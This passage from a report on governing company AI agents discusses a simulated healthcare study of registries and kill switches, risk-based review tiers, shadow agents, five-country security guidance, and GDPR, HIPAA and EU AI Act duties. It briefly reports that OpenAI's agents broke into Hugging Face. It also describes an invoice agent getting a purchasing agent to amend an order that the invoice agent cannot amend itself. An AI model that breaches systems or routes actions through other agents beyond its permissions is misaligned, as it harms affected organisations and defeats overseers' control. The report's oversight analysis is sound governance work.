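The case for central control rests partly on a simulation by Prakash and colleagues. They modelled three imaginary healthcare organisations over six months under four conditions: no governance, a registry alone, a light version of NIST's general framework for AI risk, and their own design. Their design combines a registry, automatic removal of credentials, a kill switch and rules that software enforces while agents run. It reduced incidents by 56% to 63% compared with no governance.

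The researchers assumed all the probabilities behind that result, including how often problems occur and how often each kind of governance detects them. They also gave their own design automatic removal and enforcement, but didn't explicitly give these to the registry alone or the light framework. So the simulation shows what follows if those functions work, but not whether they would work in a hospital. Two other results are useful warnings about stopping partway through introducing the system, which lost about 80% of the benefit, and about central coordination, whose overhead grew faster than the number of agents.

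Sorting agents by risk would reduce the time spent on reviews. Suppose the company with 5,000 agents spends two hours every quarter reviewing each of the 250 most dangerous, and half an hour a year on each of another 1,250. The remaining 3,500 lose their access after six months unless their owners renew it. The reviews would take 2,625 hours a year, about a quarter of the original 10,000. The Next Web suggests starting with agents that can reach customer data, source code, financial workflows, live systems or people outside the company.

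However, a company can easily put an agent in the wrong tier. The invoice agent in the chair example can get the purchasing agent to amend an order, though it looks fairly harmless because it can't amend one itself. The company should rate an agent by what it can cause through other agents as well as by its own permissions, and rate it again whenever someone connects it to a new tool or agent.

Dividing control between departments and a central team seems best. Departments can own their agents and approve low-risk ones under common rules, while the central team approves any agent that can move money, change live systems or delegate to an agent that can. The central team should also keep the registry, since no department can see a chain of delegation that crosses several others.

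### Whether strict approval creates more shadow agents

Critics of central approval argue that employees will bypass it. Google Cloud says that blocking earlier generative AI was ineffective and in many cases increased the risk of shadow AI. Reco, citing data on its customers, says that 71% of knowledge workers still use AI tools without approval, and that employees whose companies blocked ChatGPT moved to products such as Otter.ai, Claude and Perplexity.

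Reco's numbers don't show that blocking causes more shadow AI. OpenAI still accounted for 53% of the shadow AI activity it recorded, so much of the use hadn't moved away from ChatGPT's maker. Employees might also have tried the other products without a block. Testing for an effect would require comparing similar companies with and without a block, or the same company before and after one. Many of the shadow systems in the German and Swiss study developed under relaxed rules, so strictness can't be the only cause.

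The objection still has some force, because a slow approval process gives people a reason to avoid it. If strict approval led employees to hide their agents, the company would find and retire fewer of them. In the growth model, with a reproduction rate of 0.10, the number of agents would no longer have a ceiling if the retirement rate fell from 15% to below 10%.

Supporters of approval can answer that agents are easier to control than chatbots. An employee can use a chatbot in any browser, but an agent that updates the purchasing system needs access to it. If that system accepts only registered accounts, approval makes agents more visible, except for those that run in an employee's logged-in session.

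To speed up approval, a company could publish a standard set of permissions, such as reading one mailbox and drafting documents up to a fixed monthly cost, and approve within minutes any agent that needs nothing more. A clerk would then have little reason to hide an invoice agent, and the central team could spend its time on requests for permission to make payments.

### Official guidance and legal duties

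The broadest official advice on agents in 2026 came from six cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, which the Australian Signals Directorate published in May, recommends using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests looking for simpler solutions first, including dropping a process that isn't worth doing.

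Following that advice strictly would rule out many agents that companies already use. An agent that drafts invoices for a person to approve might count as low-risk, though invoices can contain sensitive data. The purchasing agent that ordered the chairs would be hard to defend, because it could spend money without anyone's approval.

In a summary of the guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) asks organisations to introduce agents gradually, with strict limits on privileges, continuous monitoring, strong identity management and human oversight. According to the full document, checking permissions only when an agent starts is dangerous because an attacker can exploit a permission decision that is no longer valid. The document recommends managing agents within existing security frameworks, which should make the advice easier to adopt than a separate programme for AI. The Directorate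 urged care again in July after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026).

These are recommendations. Legal duties mostly come from laws that cover data or AI systems in general, and apply to agents only in some circumstances.

The GDPR comes closest to requiring an inventory of agents. Canale and Soulis point out that an organisation must know which outside processors receive personal data. If the clerk's unregistered agent sends invoices with people's names to a model provider, the company may unknowingly be failing in that duty. But a list of processors would not necessarily identify the agents, because ten agents might use the same provider.

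Prakash and colleagues explain that HIPAA, the US law on patients' health information, has no specific controls for agents but requires access and audit controls on systems that handle such information. A hospital whose agents all share one account would find it hard to show from its logs which agent had opened a patient's record.

The EU's AI Act has rules on human oversight and logs for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. In April 2026, Kurtz and Krawiecka expected the main requirements for these systems to apply from 2 August. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that took effect in July, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review.

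Since February 2025, the AI Act has required organisations that provide or deploy AI systems to take steps to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, though the Omnibus weakened this to a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". It isn't clear how the duty applies to shadow agents, because an employer may not legally be the deployer of a tool that an employee uses without permission, and Canale and Soulis leave that question open. Where the duty applies, they regard a notice explaining the company's AI policy as the kind of measure the law asks for, but they don't claim it is enough on its own. Where the employer isn't the deployer, they call the notice good practice rather than compliance.
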